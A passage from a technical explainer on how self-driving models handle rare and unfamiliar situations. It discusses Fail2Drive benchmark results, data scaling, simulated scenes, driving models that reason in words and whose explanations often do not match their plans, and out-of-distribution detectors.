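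A more common version involves the car's own speed. A stationary car is nearly always still stationary a fraction of a second later, so a model that receives the car's speed as an input may learn that a stopped car stays stopped. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) lists this as one of several forms of causal confusion, each of which has needed its own fix. It argues that when a model can get part of the right answer exactly by copying one of its inputs, no amount of data will remove the shortcut. De Haan and colleagues proposed finding the true causes by letting the model act, or by asking an expert what to do in selected situations. Some researchers attribute the same failures to the drift that Ross and Bagnell analysed, and in practice drift and causal confusion are hard to separate.

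A model that takes a shortcut, reacting to a sign instead of an obstacle, drives no worse as long as the two always appear together. A good score on ordinary test routes is therefore weak evidence that a model has understood why drivers do what they do. Tests that deliberately show one without the other provide better evidence.

### The Fail2Drive experiment

*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, April 2026) is a test of this kind from a team in Tübingen. It contains 100 pairs of routes in CARLA, the simulator that most academic driving research uses. Both routes in a pair follow the same road with the same traffic. One contains a standard CARLA situation or no special event, and the other contains one targeted change, such as an animal crossing the road where a pedestrian normally would. The changes come from 17 new classes of scenario, and the rules forbid developers from training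 on any of them. The routes average only 219 metres, so each failure has one likely cause.

The researchers used two standard scores. The success rate (SR) is the share of routes that a model completes without an infraction. The driving score (DS) is the share of the route completed, reduced by penalties for collisions and other infractions. They combined the two with a harmonic mean, 2 × DS × SR ÷ (DS + SR), which is low if either score is low. They expressed each drop as a share of the starting score, so SimLingo's fall from 79.3% to 55.0% is a 30.6% drop.

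They tested seven learned models and one set of hand-written rules, running each three times and averaging the results. These are the success rates:

| Model | What it receives | Familiar routes | Changed routes | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | One camera | 39.1% | 31.4% | 19.7% |
| UniAD | Six cameras | 36.3% | 27.6% | 24.0% |
| Orion | Six cameras (uses a language model) | 52.0% | 46.0% | 11.5% |
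| HiP-AD | Six cameras | 70.7% | 56.7% | 19.8% |
| SimLingo | One camera (uses a vision-language model) | 79.3% | 55.0% | 30.6% |
| TransFuser++ | Camera and lidar | 78.5% | 61.1% | 22.2% |
| PlanT 2.0 | Object positions from the simulator | 85.0% | 58.0% | 31.8% |
| PDMLite-F2D (rules) | The simulator's true state | 97.0% | 95.3% | 1.8% |

On average, the seven learned models lost 22.8% of their success rate. Gerstenecker and colleagues looked more closely at the four that drove reliably on familiar routes: HiP-AD, SimLingo, TransFuser++ and PlanT 2.0. Their combined score fell by 53.6% on average where the scene called for new behaviour, and by about 34% where they had to steer round an unfamiliar obstacle or layout. It fell by only 7.2% where they had to slow down or stop for something unfamiliar ahead. The models also coped well with distractions that needed no reaction, such as a crowd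 standing on the pavement.

The models therefore did worst when they needed an unfamiliar action, and this mattered more than how strange the scene looked. A zebra on the road is unusual, but it requires the same braking as a pedestrian. Even the correct reactions to animals relied on a shortcut. Models with an object detector were more likely to react correctly to deer and zebras, which have long, visible legs, and HiP-AD drew its "pedestrian" box around the legs. These models often missed or misidentified pigs and crocodiles.

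### Four scenes that broke the models

In one type of scenario, trucks, vans or hay bales block the whole road. The obstacle disappears after 60 seconds, so a car that stops and waits can finish the route. PlanT 2.0's combined score fell by 69.5%, even though the simulator supplied the exact position of every object. TransFuser++'s score fell the least, by 26.7%, but it still did not reliably stop. In one run it correctly detected a vehicle across its path but planned to carry on at full speed. The Waymo car at the flooded road also detected the danger but responded wrongly.

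A wall across the road was even harder. Four of the five walls showed a full-size photograph of a road. All four models fell from a combined score of around 100 to zero. SimLingo adjusted its path to follow the road in the photograph and correctly identified a car in it. TransFuser++ failed even though it uses lidar, which measures distance and should detect a flat surface regardless of what is printed on it. The photograph can't be the whole explanation, because the models also failed at the fifth wall, which showed plain brick.

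Pedestrians walking along the lane call for a simpler response: slowing down and staying behind them, or overtaking safely. The models often came too close and hit pedestrians who paused. SimLingo collided in 87% of cases, and its combined score fell from 98.5 to 19.7. When it described its reasoning in words, it often mentioned a car or cyclist that did not exist. It did slow down, so it had detected something ahead, but its explanation came from situations in its training. The generated language is not reliably useful on standard routes either. *BLUE* (Ling, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that it improved SimLingo's driving on 14.5% of the routes in a standard benchmark and made it worse on 23.6%.

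The construction site is the clearest case of a shortcut. TransFuser++ fell to zero when the researchers removed the main warning sign, though it had scored only 33.2 at the standard site. PlanT 2.0 fell from a perfect 100 to zero when they removed the cones and left the large sign standing in the road. It had the sign's exact position, but it had learned to change lane for cones. SimLingo depended less on any one cue, falling from 75.7 to 56.1.

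Gerstenecker and colleagues conclude that in unfamiliar or ambiguous scenes the models fall back on memorised driving patterns, usually following the lane, instead of stopping or waiting. An imitation loss would be expected to produce this behaviour, because following the lane is the most common action in the recordings and every obstacle in the standard training scenes leaves room to get past. The training data had no examples of a driver waiting in front of a blocked road, and nothing in the loss taught the models to slow down when uncertain.

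The 53.6% figure probably overstates the effect of novelty. For the blocked road, the wall and the pedestrians in the lane, the matching familiar route is an open road with no special event, so some of the drop may come from the difficulty of the new scene. The comparisons for construction sites and animals are cleaner because the familiar route involves the same task with standard objects. Results for individual scene types also rest on only about six pairs each, since the 100 pairs are spread over 17 classes.

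### What the rule-based expert proves

PDMLite-F2D, the hand-written rule system in the last row of the table, succeeded on 95.3% of the changed routes, far more than any learned model. But it reads the true position of everything directly from the simulator, and the researchers had extended its rules to cover the new scenarios. Its score therefore shows that the scenes are solvable, but not that rules can handle situations their programmers did not foresee.

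In *Beyond Infraction Scores*, Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026) tested the rule-based expert supplied with the same software on scenes it had not been prepared for. In one, a vending machine stuck out into the lane but left at least 2.32 metres of free road, enough for the car to pass. The expert hit the machine in all 36 runs because it avoids obstacles with a scripted sideways shift. HiP-AD, a learned model, got past cleanly in 20 of 36 runs.

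PlanT 2.0 also receives object positions from the simulator, but it learned to drive by imitation, and it had the largest relative drop in success of the seven learned models. Better sensors and object detection would therefore not solve the problem alone, because a planner can fail even with the right information.

Bulat and colleagues also found that some learned models stop for some obstacles instead of following the lane. They parked two cars on opposite sides of a road and moved them closer together until the gap closed. TransFuser++ and its successor TFv6 stopped in all 12 of their runs where the gap was too narrow, and HiP-AD stopped in 11. SimLingo and a newer model, BridgeDrive, never stopped, and BridgeDrive pushed one of the parked cars up to 55 metres.

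TFv6's ability to stop did not carry over well to other situations, though. When it had to turn left across oncoming traffic, it waited at only 6 of the 29 gaps that were too short. It also failed to drive past a vending machine and two bins in 20 of 36 runs, including some where nothing stuck out into the lane. It seems to have learned to stop for certain kinds of scene rather than to judge whether there was room.

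Their study also shows a flaw in the driving score, which can be higher for hitting cars than for stopping. On the blocked widths, SimLingo drove through, hit the cars and averaged 52.2. The models that always stopped averaged about 40, because this blockage never clears and a stopped car can't complete the route. Gerstenecker and colleagues reduced this problem by removing their obstacles after a minute. Their success rate is also a more reliable measure, since a run with a collision can't count as a success.

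### Later scores

Newer models drive much better in CARLA. *AutoAgent0* (October 2026) gives Fail2Drive results for several of them. Teams have since tried adding software around the models without retraining them. The table again shows success rates. The figures for BridgeDrive come from different teams' runs, so differences of a point or two mean little.

| System | Familiar routes | Changed routes | Relative drop |
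|---|---|---|---|
| AlignDrive | 75.7% | 62.7% | 17% |
| BevAD | 83.3% | 68.7% | 18% |
| TFv6 | 93.3% | 70.7% | 24% |
| BridgeDrive | 95.0% | 75.0% | 21% |
| BridgeDrive with a wider choice of paths | 98.0% | 78.0% | 20% |
| BridgeDrive with *AutoAgent0* | 95.3% | 85.3% | 10% |

The best single model now succeeds on 75% of the changed routes, compared with 61% for the best model in the original test. But the relative drop in success from unchanged to changed routes is still close to the original average of 22.8%. The newer models drive better on both kinds of route, but they are almost as sensitive to change as the earlier ones.

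In *Expand-and-Prune*, Schmidt, Fedurko and colleagues (2026) got the 78% result by giving BridgeDrive more possible paths to choose from, including some carried over from its previous plan. This too improved driving on both familiar and changed routes.

*AutoAgent0* did more to close the gap. It checks each planned path against a separate description of the scene. If it rejects them all, a vision-language model chooses another manoeuvre, such as waiting, reversing or driving round the obstacle. With a weaker driving model, SparseDriveV2, success on changed routes rose from 52.7% to 81.0%. Some of the gain comes from extra detectors that the researchers trained for pedestrians and static obstacles.

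Tests of the separate parts show that the car needs a better plan as well as a way to stop a bad one. With the path checks alone, SparseDriveV2's collisions fell from 0.445 to 0.095 per route, but its average success over both kinds of route fell from 63.4% to 60.0%. The car often had no better plan to replace the one it stopped. A simpler monitor, which slowed the car whenever the planner did not clearly favour one of its possible paths, cut success on the changed routes from 52.5% to 32.5%. That result comes from one monitor on one model, so it is weak evidence about planners that take uncertainty into account from the start.

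*ROSE-Drive* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest score. It combined BridgeDrive with a set of driving skills, such as passing an obstacle and returning to the lane, and succeeded on 96.5% of routes, averaged over both kinds, compared with 85.0% for BridgeDrive alone. However, AI coding agents had revised the skills using records of drives on Fail2Drive itself, which its creators meant purely as a test. The score shows that engineers can fix these failures once they have seen them, much as Waymo does after a recall.

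An earlier version of the system, frozen before any of that revision, is better evidence about new situations. It raised average success over both kinds of route from 67.2% to 80.0% for SimLingo and from 64.0% to 82.0% for another model, AutoMoT. The developers had not yet used the scenes where these gains occurred, so at least some of the skills carried over.

### From the simulator to the street

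These percentages can't be applied to a commercial fleet. CARLA has a small stock of objects and scripted events, which makes shortcuts unusually easy to learn. In its standard scenario, for example, a parked car in the way is always in the same position, and pedestrians appear only when they matter to the scenario. Real streets have many pedestrians who don't affect how the car should drive, so a model trained on real streets is less likely to learn to treat every pedestrian as a signal. Waymo's cars also have a separate layer that checks the planned path and people who can help remotely, while most of the models in the original test had neither.

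Results from the CARLA simulator are not fully repeatable. Bulat and colleagues ran one scene five times with the same settings and got two different outcomes, with driving scores of 53.7 and 32.2. Averaging over several runs reduces this noise but doesn't remove it.

Gerstenecker and colleagues limit their claims to simulation, and argue that doing well in CARLA is necessary but not sufficient for doing well on real roads. It may not even be necessary, since a model trained on real camera images could drive well on real roads but fail in CARLA because the simulated graphics differ from its training images.

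The weakness also appears outside CARLA. Gao and colleagues left CARLA out of their tests because models can overfit to it, and used simulators that reconstruct real streets from recorded drives. Five of the models each had a "home" simulator, which their developers had used to train them or report results. These models passed an average of 64% of turns in their home simulators and 36% in the other two. Turning at a junction is routine, yet changing the simulator was enough to show how much the models depended on familiar conditions.

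Waymo's record fits the pattern only in part. When its cars drive between cones into a closed lane, it looks very much like a model falling back on lane-following, but Waymo says the software also ranked other hazards too highly. During the San Francisco power cut, its cars did the opposite and stopped where they were. A company could test the idea directly by running its software through a reconstructed construction site with and without the warning sign. Waymo already trains its model in simulation, so it should have most of what it needs for this test.

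## Can more data, simulation and reasoning models make the unexpected familiar?

A driving model that generalised well enough would respond correctly to a new scene whether or not the car flagged it as new. Detecting novelty would then matter much less, and companies could concentrate on making the model more capable.

Ed Olson, who runs the driverless-car company May Mobility, comes close to this view. Olson told Tech Brew that trying to collect every edge case "doesn't work very well" because new ones keep appearing. Olson thinks a 16-year-old fresh from driving lessons copes better because the teenager can reason through unfamiliar situations. The chip maker NVIDIA took a similar position at the CES 2026 trade show. According to GamesBeat's *Nvidia unveils Alpamayo family of open AI models for autonomous vehicles*, the company said that rare cases require models that can reason about cause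 and effect, especially outside what they were trained on.

If reasoning works as well as Olson and NVIDIA hope, cars would have little need for detectors, though neither argued that cars can do without them.

### Why rare examples teach so little

In imitation learning, one recorded moment showing a race marshal, among a million others, barely changes the average error. *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2024) describes a related problem, in which noise from ordinary examples obscures what a model could learn from the rare ones.

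At each training step, the program uses a batch of examples to estimate how it should adjust the model's internal numbers. Suppose only dangerous moments carry useful information for the task. Ordinary moments push the numbers in various directions that cancel out on average, but they don't cancel exactly in any single batch. Let *p* be the share of moments that are dangerous, and let *r* = −log₁₀ *p*, so that *r* is 6 for one moment in a million. Liu and Feng prove that

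variance of the estimate from all moments ≥ 10^*r* × variance of the estimate from dangerous moments only

For one moment in a million, the variance is at least a million times larger. The typical error is the square root of the variance, so it is at least a thousand times larger.

The proof assumes that ordinary moments push the model as strongly as dangerous ones, and that these ordinary pushes cancel out on average. These assumptions fit Liu and Feng's earlier task of teaching simulated traffic to challenge a self-driving car. They are less suited to learning to drive, because ordinary moments teach steering and braking that a car also needs in an emergency. The factor of a million is therefore too pessimistic for a whole driving model, but the problem is real. Liu and Feng also point out that the problem gets worse as cars improve, since safer cars produce fewer dangerous moments to learn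 from.

Researchers suggest making better use of rare data, improving how well driving systems generalise and reason, and reducing how often dangerous situations arise.

### Estimating what the fleet has not met

A company can estimate how much of the long tail is still missing from its records. The Good-Turing estimate, named after the codebreakers I. J. Good and Alan Turing, uses only the events already recorded:

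chance that the next event is of an unseen kind ≈ *N*₁ ÷ *N*

*N* is the number of events recorded so far, and *N*₁ is the number of kinds recorded exactly once. This works because if we remove one event at random from the records, its kind disappears only if it had occurred once, and the chance of picking such an event is *N*₁ ÷ *N*.

In the earlier illustration, each of 10,000 kinds of rare event occurred once in 100 million miles on average. After 200 million miles, a fleet would have recorded about 20,000 events and met about 2,700 kinds exactly once. The estimate is therefore 2,700 ÷ 20,000, or 13.5%. This matches the true figure, since about 1,350 of the 10,000 kinds would not have appeared, but the company could calculate the estimate without knowing how many kinds exist.

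Suppose, again for illustration, that there are another 100,000 kinds of rare event, each ten times rarer. After 200 million miles, about 48% of rare events would be of a kind the fleet had never encountered, or about 380 events a week at four million miles a week. After two billion miles, the share would fall to about 7%, or 54 events a week, which is still several a day.

The estimate assumes that streets stay the same, so it misses new inventions and new police tactics. It also depends on how finely events are sorted into kinds. If closed ramps, coned-off lanes and police traffic breaks count as three kinds instead of one, the fleet has more kinds left to encounter. Generalisation effectively makes the kinds broader, which is why Olson's argument is plausible even if the tail of rare events is very long.

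### What more driving data buys

*Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Naumann, Gu and colleagues, 2025) measured how a simple driving model improves as its training data grows from 16 to 8,192 hours. The model used camera images to plan the next three seconds of driving. The researchers measured the distance between the end of its plan and where the human driver had actually been.

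The error fell more and more slowly as driving data was added. At 8,192 hours it averaged 0.91 metres. Naumann and colleagues estimated that reducing it by another 1% would take about 4,000 more hours of driving, 3% about 29,000, and 5% about 273,000. They warn that even these estimates tend to be optimistic. A fleet of 4,000 cars driving ten hours a day could record 273,000 hours in a week, but the model would gain little from the extra data. According to the fitted curve, even unlimited data would reduce the error by only about 7%.

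Whether less common manoeuvres improve at the same rate as common ones depends on how much data there already is. Lane keeping made up 91.8% of the data, turns 5.2% and lane changes 3%. Over the whole range, lane keeping improved more than lane changing. But when the data doubled from 4,096 to 8,192 hours, the error fell by about 2.5% for both, and by 3.5% for turns. A larger model helped the less common manoeuvres most. It matched the smaller model's final accuracy with 64% less data for lane keeping, 68% less for turns and 78% less for lane changes.

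This is mildly encouraging, but lane changes make up 3% of the data, so they are at least a hundred times as common as the rare long-tail scenes that Waymo has picked out of its own driving records.

Better predictions also don't guarantee better driving. When Naumann and colleagues let their models drive on a simulated highway, the distance the car travelled before leaving the road stopped increasing at about one kilometre, after 256 hours of training data. They attribute this partly to the drift that Ross and Bagnell analysed. *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar result with 4 million recorded examples. The error in the model's plans fell steadily with more data, although halving it would take about 40 times as much. In simulated driving, safety improved quickly at first and then more slowly.

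Waymo's *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025), however, reports that performance in simulated driving also improved with scale. Waymo used a different kind of model, which predicts other road users' movements together with the car's own. The plateau may therefore come from simple imitation models rather than from a general limit on what more data can achieve.

### Choosing the data

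Selecting the right data works better than adding more of everything. Zheng and colleagues' model handled two manoeuvres between main roads and side roads badly, so they gave it about four times as many examples of each while keeping the total amount of data the same. The error fell by a third for one manoeuvre and by about a quarter for the other, for which they added fewer than 2,000 examples.

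They also produced some of the best evidence for generalisation. They removed all examples of two kinds of situation from the training data, including one in which the car has to steer round an obstacle at highway speed. With 50,000 training examples, the model did worse on these than on similar situations in the training data. With 2 million, most of the gap closed, and the model's error on the highway obstacle was lower than on the familiar situations used for comparison. It had apparently combined what it learned about driving fast with what it learned about steering round things slowly.

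These were new combinations of familiar skills, and the model only had to plan a few seconds of driving from a human driver's position. The police traffic break on Interstate 280 required a familiar skill, staying behind another car, but also an understanding of what the patrol cars were doing.

Selection also requires knowing what to look for. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team at Waymo searched its driving records for rare scenes. In a trial on 6.4 million miles, automatic rules and a language model picked out 0.1% of the driving. Human reviewers kept 30% of that, leaving 0.03%. The search rules covered scenes such as flooded roads, construction closures, and people in uniform directing traffic.

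All three became the subjects of Waymo recalls in 2026. Waymo made this dataset for outside researchers, so the search rules don't show what its own cars trained on. They do show that the company already knew about these kinds of events and could find examples, so its difficulty was not simply a failure to think of them.

### Generating scenes that nobody recorded

Simulation can supply examples that a fleet would take decades to encounter. In February 2026, Waymo adopted the Waymo World Model, which generates the camera and lidar data that a car would receive in an imagined scene. It builds on Genie 3, Google's general model for generating interactive environments. Starting from a general model helps because it has already learned the appearance of many things that no Waymo car has recorded.

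Engineers can control a scene in three ways. They can change the car's actions, for example to see what would have happened if it had braked earlier. They can rearrange the road and the other road users. They can also describe in words what the scene should contain, such as snow on the Golden Gate Bridge, a tornado or an elephant in the road. The model can also turn dashcam or phone videos into simulations, so the whole fleet could practise on a strange event that one person filmed.

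Press reports credit the system with helping Waymo to launch in 11 cities, but Waymo's public accounts don't isolate its effect on how the cars handle rare events. Adopting the system did not prevent the closed-lane incidents of November, which came nine months later. That is weak evidence against the approach, because nobody outside the company knows whether Waymo had simulated such closures.

A smaller experiment gives a better idea of what generated data can do. *M4World* (2026) presents another model that generates driving scenes, and tests whether it can help a perception system recognise trucks hauling trees. Hundreds of thousands of hours of driving had yielded fewer than five clips of such trucks. After the generator was adapted to those clips and the perception system trained on its output, the system found the trucks much more often and did about as well as before on ordinary objects.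 A few real examples were therefore enough to improve recognition of one rare object, but someone first had to notice that the system was missing it.

*FPD-Drive* (2026) generated 158,800 scenes to train a driving model, and people specified by hand which objects appeared and where. The need for somebody to think of the scenes is one objection to simulation, though a weaker one now that a language model can suggest them by the thousand. Traffic breaks are a well-known police technique in California, so a language model asked to list unusual events on the state's freeways would have a good chance of including them.

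Realism is probably the harder problem. A generator can produce a convincing picture of a flood without representing how deep the water is or when a car would start to float. In a simulated traffic break, the patrol car has to react believably if the driving software tries to overtake, or the software may learn that overtaking works. Somebody also has to define the correct response. Penalising collisions is enough for an elephant, but it won't catch a car that wrongly overtakes a line of police vehicles without hitting anything.

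### Models that bring outside knowledge

Developers build a vision-language-action model (VLA) by taking a model trained on images and text from the internet and training it to drive. They hope the model can recognise a parade or a police cordon before its driving training begins.

NVIDIA introduced the best-known example in *Alpamayo-R1* (2025). According to *Training Cars to Reason*, the model receives text commands, the car's recent movements and two seconds of video from four cameras. It produces a written explanation and a path for the next 6.4 seconds. The explanation is meant to link the scene to what the car should do, for example that it should slow down and move left because a lane is closed ahead.

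Its successor, Alpamayo 2 Super, is much larger, with 32 billion parameters for reasoning and 2 billion for planning the path. NVIDIA reports an average error of 0.911 metres over 6.4 seconds on 1,434 challenging samples. But that figure uses the best of six proposed paths, and a car on the road has to choose one without knowing which is best.

*SteerVLA* (Gao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) separates reasoning from driving more clearly. One model analyses the scene and writes an instruction such as "accelerate and make a wide left turn, cautiously monitoring the junction", and a second model turns this into a path. If an accident blocks the lane and the car ahead moves into the oncoming lane to get past, the first model should infer that traffic in both directions is now sharing that lane and write an instruction to proceed slowly.

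The researchers trained both models using detailed descriptions of recorded driving written by a language model. In the CARLA simulator, SteerVLA beat the best earlier system by 4.77 points in overall driving score, and by 8.04 points on 11 kinds of long-tail scenario. The larger gain on difficult scenes would be expected if general knowledge helps. But these scenarios come from a standard benchmark and include construction zones and blocked junctions, so they test known difficulties rather than surprises.

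SteerVLA's second model also waits for the first at every step. A simulator can pause while a model runs, but a car at 65 mph travels 29 metres every second. NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) treats fitting these models into a car's own computer as a separate engineering problem. In *HERMES* (Tang, You and colleagues, 2026), a large model in the cloud describes unusual hazards for a smaller model that plans the path. The experiments used descriptions prepared in advance, so they don't test whether a description would arrive in time.

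Developers can also improve driving without making models larger or adding language. *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026), by the research group KE:SAI, describes a camera-only model with 68 million parameters that the group trained in under a day on one eight-chip machine. The model scored higher than Alpamayo 1 and 1.5 in AlpaSim, NVIDIA's driving simulator.

### Scoring plans in rare situations

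The scenes that Waymo's team selected became WOD-E2E, a public dataset of 4,021 short clips. In each clip, reviewers choose the moment when the car must make an important decision. They then consider three possible paths for the next five seconds and rate each from 0 to 10, deducting points for danger, illegal driving, late reactions, unnecessary braking and hesitation. At least one of the three paths has to be good.

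The Rater Feedback Score compares a model's plan with these paths at three and five seconds. At speeds above about 25 mph, the plan earns a path's full rating if it is within 1 metre sideways and 4 metres lengthways after three seconds. After five seconds, the limits are 1.8 and 7.2 metres. At lower speeds they shrink, to half these distances when the car is moving at walking pace. Outside the limits, the score is

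rating × 0.1^(*m* − 1)

where *m* is the error divided by the limit, in whichever direction this is larger. Suppose a plan is 1.5 metres to the side of a path rated 10 after three seconds. Then *m* is 1.5, and the plan scores about 3.2. If it is back within the limits after five seconds, it scores 10 there and about 6.6 overall. The best match among the three paths counts, and no plan can end up with less than 4, even if it turns right when every rated path turns left.

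Of the models Xu and colleagues list, Poutine, which uses a language model, scored highest at 7.99. Two others that reason in words scored 7.74 and 7.56. Models without language scored between 7.54 and 7.78, so models that reason in words did not reliably score higher. In a separate test, training a general model on the dataset's rare scenes raised its score only from 7.14 to 7.22.

A plan that scores 8 out of 10 may still be unsafe. In *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?*, Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026) asked people to compare models' plans with an expert's driving in 151 of these scenes. The reviewers judged that 65% of the plans from the researchers' own version of Poutine introduced at least one threat that the expert had avoided, as did 51% of the plans from RAP, a model without language. Even among the plans with the highest Rater Feedback Scores, 40% added a threat.

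The researchers told people to flag anything that might plausibly become dangerous, and their list of 32 threats includes poor-quality driving, so those percentages are not crash rates. A smaller share, 17% of Poutine's plans and 9% of RAP's, added a collision threat. These are still high rates for models that lead a benchmark of rare situations.

### When the words and the driving disagree

General knowledge helps only if it affects how the car drives. Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026) tested whether it does in *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*, using a new collection of a thousand unusual scenes, including accidents, road closures and bad weather. They scored plans from 0 for a crash to 10 for driving like an expert, with 4 for a reasonable path that ignores the navigation instruction.

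Three models that don't reason in words scored between 2.74 and 3.52. Of the four driving models that do, three scored above that range, with Alpamayo 2 the highest at 5.06. The fourth, AutoVLA, scored 3.13. These results support the view that models that reason in words generalise better, although the models also differ in size and training data.

The researchers then had the models plan without the reasoning. They also checked how often a model's plan included every steering and speed change described in its reasoning.

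| Model | Score with reasoning | Score without reasoning | Scenes where the plan fully matched the words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 2 | 5.06 | 5.10 | 14% |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 4.69 | 4.81 | 16% |
| OneVL | 3.91 | 3.85 | 39% |
| AutoVLA | 3.13 | 3.30 | 29% |

Alpamayo 2's better performance in unusual scenes doesn't come from the explanation it writes before planning. Removing this reasoning made almost no difference, and the two Alpamayo models still produced largely sensible paths when Wagner and colleagues turned the models' explanations into nonsense.

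A full match is a strict test, because one wrong action out of four counts as a failure. On average, 56% of the actions Alpamayo 2 described matched its plan, which is still far too low for anyone to rely on its descriptions to know what the car is about to do. SimLingo's explanations in Fail2Drive were similarly unreliable.

In eight of the ten models tested, including general-purpose ones, the described actions were usually better than the planned ones, so the mismatch doesn't always mean that the reasoning is bad. When the researchers used a simple motion model to carry out AutoVLA's described actions directly, its score rose from 3.13 to 3.90. These models seem to contain knowledge about unusual scenes that their driving doesn't fully use. The exceptions were the Alpamayo models, whose plans were better than the actions they described.

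Connecting words to actions looks like a solvable engineering problem, which is encouraging for the reasoning approach. But we can learn little from today's results about how well a car would drive if it really did act on its reasoning.

### Patching one street at a time

Some failures recur in the same place, so a company could fix them there without waiting for a model that can handle every construction site. *CLAP* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proposes learning a small correction for each troublesome stretch of road. Cars upload recordings of places where they drove poorly, and a central server computes the correction. Other cars download it when they reach the same place.

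The correction is a soft prompt, a short list of numbers inserted into the driving model's input alongside the camera images. Training adjusts only these numbers, not the model itself, until the model's plans are closer to the recorded human driving. To avoid worsening ordinary driving on the same road, CLAP first learns what distinguishes difficult moments from normal ones in the model's internal representation. It then learns the correction, with a penalty for changing how the model represents normal moments.

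An early experiment with a simpler version of the method compared local corrections, one for each of four places, with a single correction shared by all four. Without correction, the model's average error on difficult moments was 1.585 metres. The shared correction reduced it to 1.430 metres and the local ones to 1.317 metres. On normal driving, the shared correction made the model 5% less accurate, while the local ones made it 11.7% more accurate. The full method reduced error on difficult moments by 24% across several models, with no loss of accuracy on normal driving.

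The shared correction did worse even though it had four times as many difficult examples to learn from. This is slight evidence that lessons from one construction site don't carry over easily to the next, though a soft prompt is a very limited way to teach a model.

Local patches suit a badly marked junction or roadworks that last a month. They can't help the first car to arrive, and they wouldn't help with a traffic break, which could happen on any freeway and end within minutes. Waymo's lists of planned closures have a similar limit, and its cars entered closed lanes again after the company had improved the lists.

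### What would make the remainder safe to ignore

Better data and better generalisation multiply each other's effects. In the illustration with two groups of rare events, a fleet that has driven 200 million miles meets about 380 events of unseen kinds each week. If its model handles 90% of them correctly by generalising, 38 go wrong. If the fleet has driven two billion miles, about five go wrong each week. If the model also handles 99% correctly, about one goes wrong every two weeks.

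Whether a company could ignore that depends on how serious the mistakes are. A car that waits too long behind a carnival float is a nuisance, but one that drives into deep water could kill its passengers. To show that detection is unnecessary, a company would have to measure how often its cars meet something really new, how often they handle it badly, and how much harm results. The studies here instead test models on scenes that somebody has already found, labelled or thought of, and even on those the best models often make poor plans.

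Targeted data has the strongest evidence of the three approaches for shrinking known gaps. Simulation can extend it to events that are too rare or dangerous to record, if the simulation is realistic enough. Reasoning is the only approach that could handle an event nobody anticipated, but its advantage on unusual scenes is modest so far. That advantage could grow quickly, because the models are improving fast and many of them already describe better actions than they take.

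Even then, learning from the unexpected requires somebody or something to notice it. Waymo's team had to find its rare scenes among millions of ordinary miles, and CLAP depends on identifying which moments were difficult. Motional, another driverless-car company, built a system to search its recordings because, according to its chief executive, less than 1% of them are helpful. Noticing an event days later is soon enough for training, but the first car to meet it has only a few seconds.

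## Can a car tell that a situation is new?

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector is meant to detect an unfamiliar scene while the car is still driving towards it. It scores how unfamiliar each input is and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. The input can be a whole camera image, a single pixel, or the list of numbers a network uses internally to represent the scene.

The detection rate is the share of novel inputs that set off the alarm, and the false alarm rate is the share of ordinary inputs that do. If the alarm goes off for 90 of 100 novel images and 50 of 1,000 ordinary ones, the rates are 90% and 5%. Lowering the score threshold for the alarm raises both. To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers plot one rate against the other for every possible threshold and measure the area under the curve (AUROC). AUROC equals the probability that a random novel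 input scores higher than a random ordinary one, so guessing gives 50% and a perfect detector gives 100%.

AUROC makes a detector look better than it is when novelty is rare, as Shoeb, Nowzad and Gottschalk (2025) explain in *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving*. A strange object may cover one pixel in a thousand, so a detector can wrongly flag far more pixels than the object contains and still have a low false alarm rate. Average precision is stricter because it measures the share of flagged pixels that belong to a strange object, averaged over many thresholds. *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) reports an AUROC of 93.6% and an average precision of 46.0% for the same detector on one set of road images.

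### What the detectors measure

The simplest detectors use a classifier's confidence. The part of a perception system that labels each pixel as road, car, person and so on gives every class a probability, and the score is

1 − (highest class probability)

An object that fits none of the classes should produce spread-out probabilities and a high score, but it may not, because the network computes the probabilities only from the differences between raw scores. Raw scores of 5, 1 and 0 for car, person and bicycle give "car" a probability of 97.6%. Raw scores of 2, −2 and −3 give the same probability, although they indicate a much weaker resemblance to a car. Some detectors therefore use the highest raw score instead.

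Another family measures distance from the training examples. A network converts an image into a list of numbers, its features, before labelling it. Let *z* be this list, *μ*ᶜ the average list for training examples of class *c*, and *Σ* a matrix of how the features normally vary. The usual score is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class:

smallest value over all classes *c* of (*z* − *μ*ᶜ)ᵀ *Σ*⁻¹ (*z* − *μ*ᶜ)

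With only one feature, this is the square of the number of standard deviations between the input and the nearest class average. It should work because familiar objects form clusters, and an unfamiliar one should fall outside them.

Reconstruction detectors compress an image and rebuild it, using a network trained only on ordinary scenes. The novelty score is the difference between the original and the copy, such as the average squared difference in pixel values. The network should rebuild a van better than a carnival float. However, de Martino, Aromolo and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards Real-Time PixOOD* that complex or repetitive textures also cause errors, and therefore false alarms.

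In theory, the most direct way to detect a new situation is to train a generative model on ordinary images, so that it learns their distribution and can assign a probability density *p*(*x*) to any new image *x*. The score is −log *p*(*x*), which is high for images that the training distribution would rarely produce.

An ensemble is a group of networks trained separately on the same data. They all fit the training examples but may behave differently elsewhere, so their disagreement is a measure of epistemic uncertainty:

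disagreement = *H*(average prediction) − average of *H*(each prediction)

Here *H* is entropy, which is 0 for a certain prediction and 1 bit for an even split between two classes. Suppose every network gives "car" and "pedestrian" 50% each. Both terms are 1 bit and the disagreement is 0, because the networks all give the same uncertain prediction. If half the networks give "car" 100% and the other half give "pedestrian" 100%, the average prediction still has an entropy of 1 bit, but each network's prediction has an entropy of 0, so the disagreement is 1 bit.

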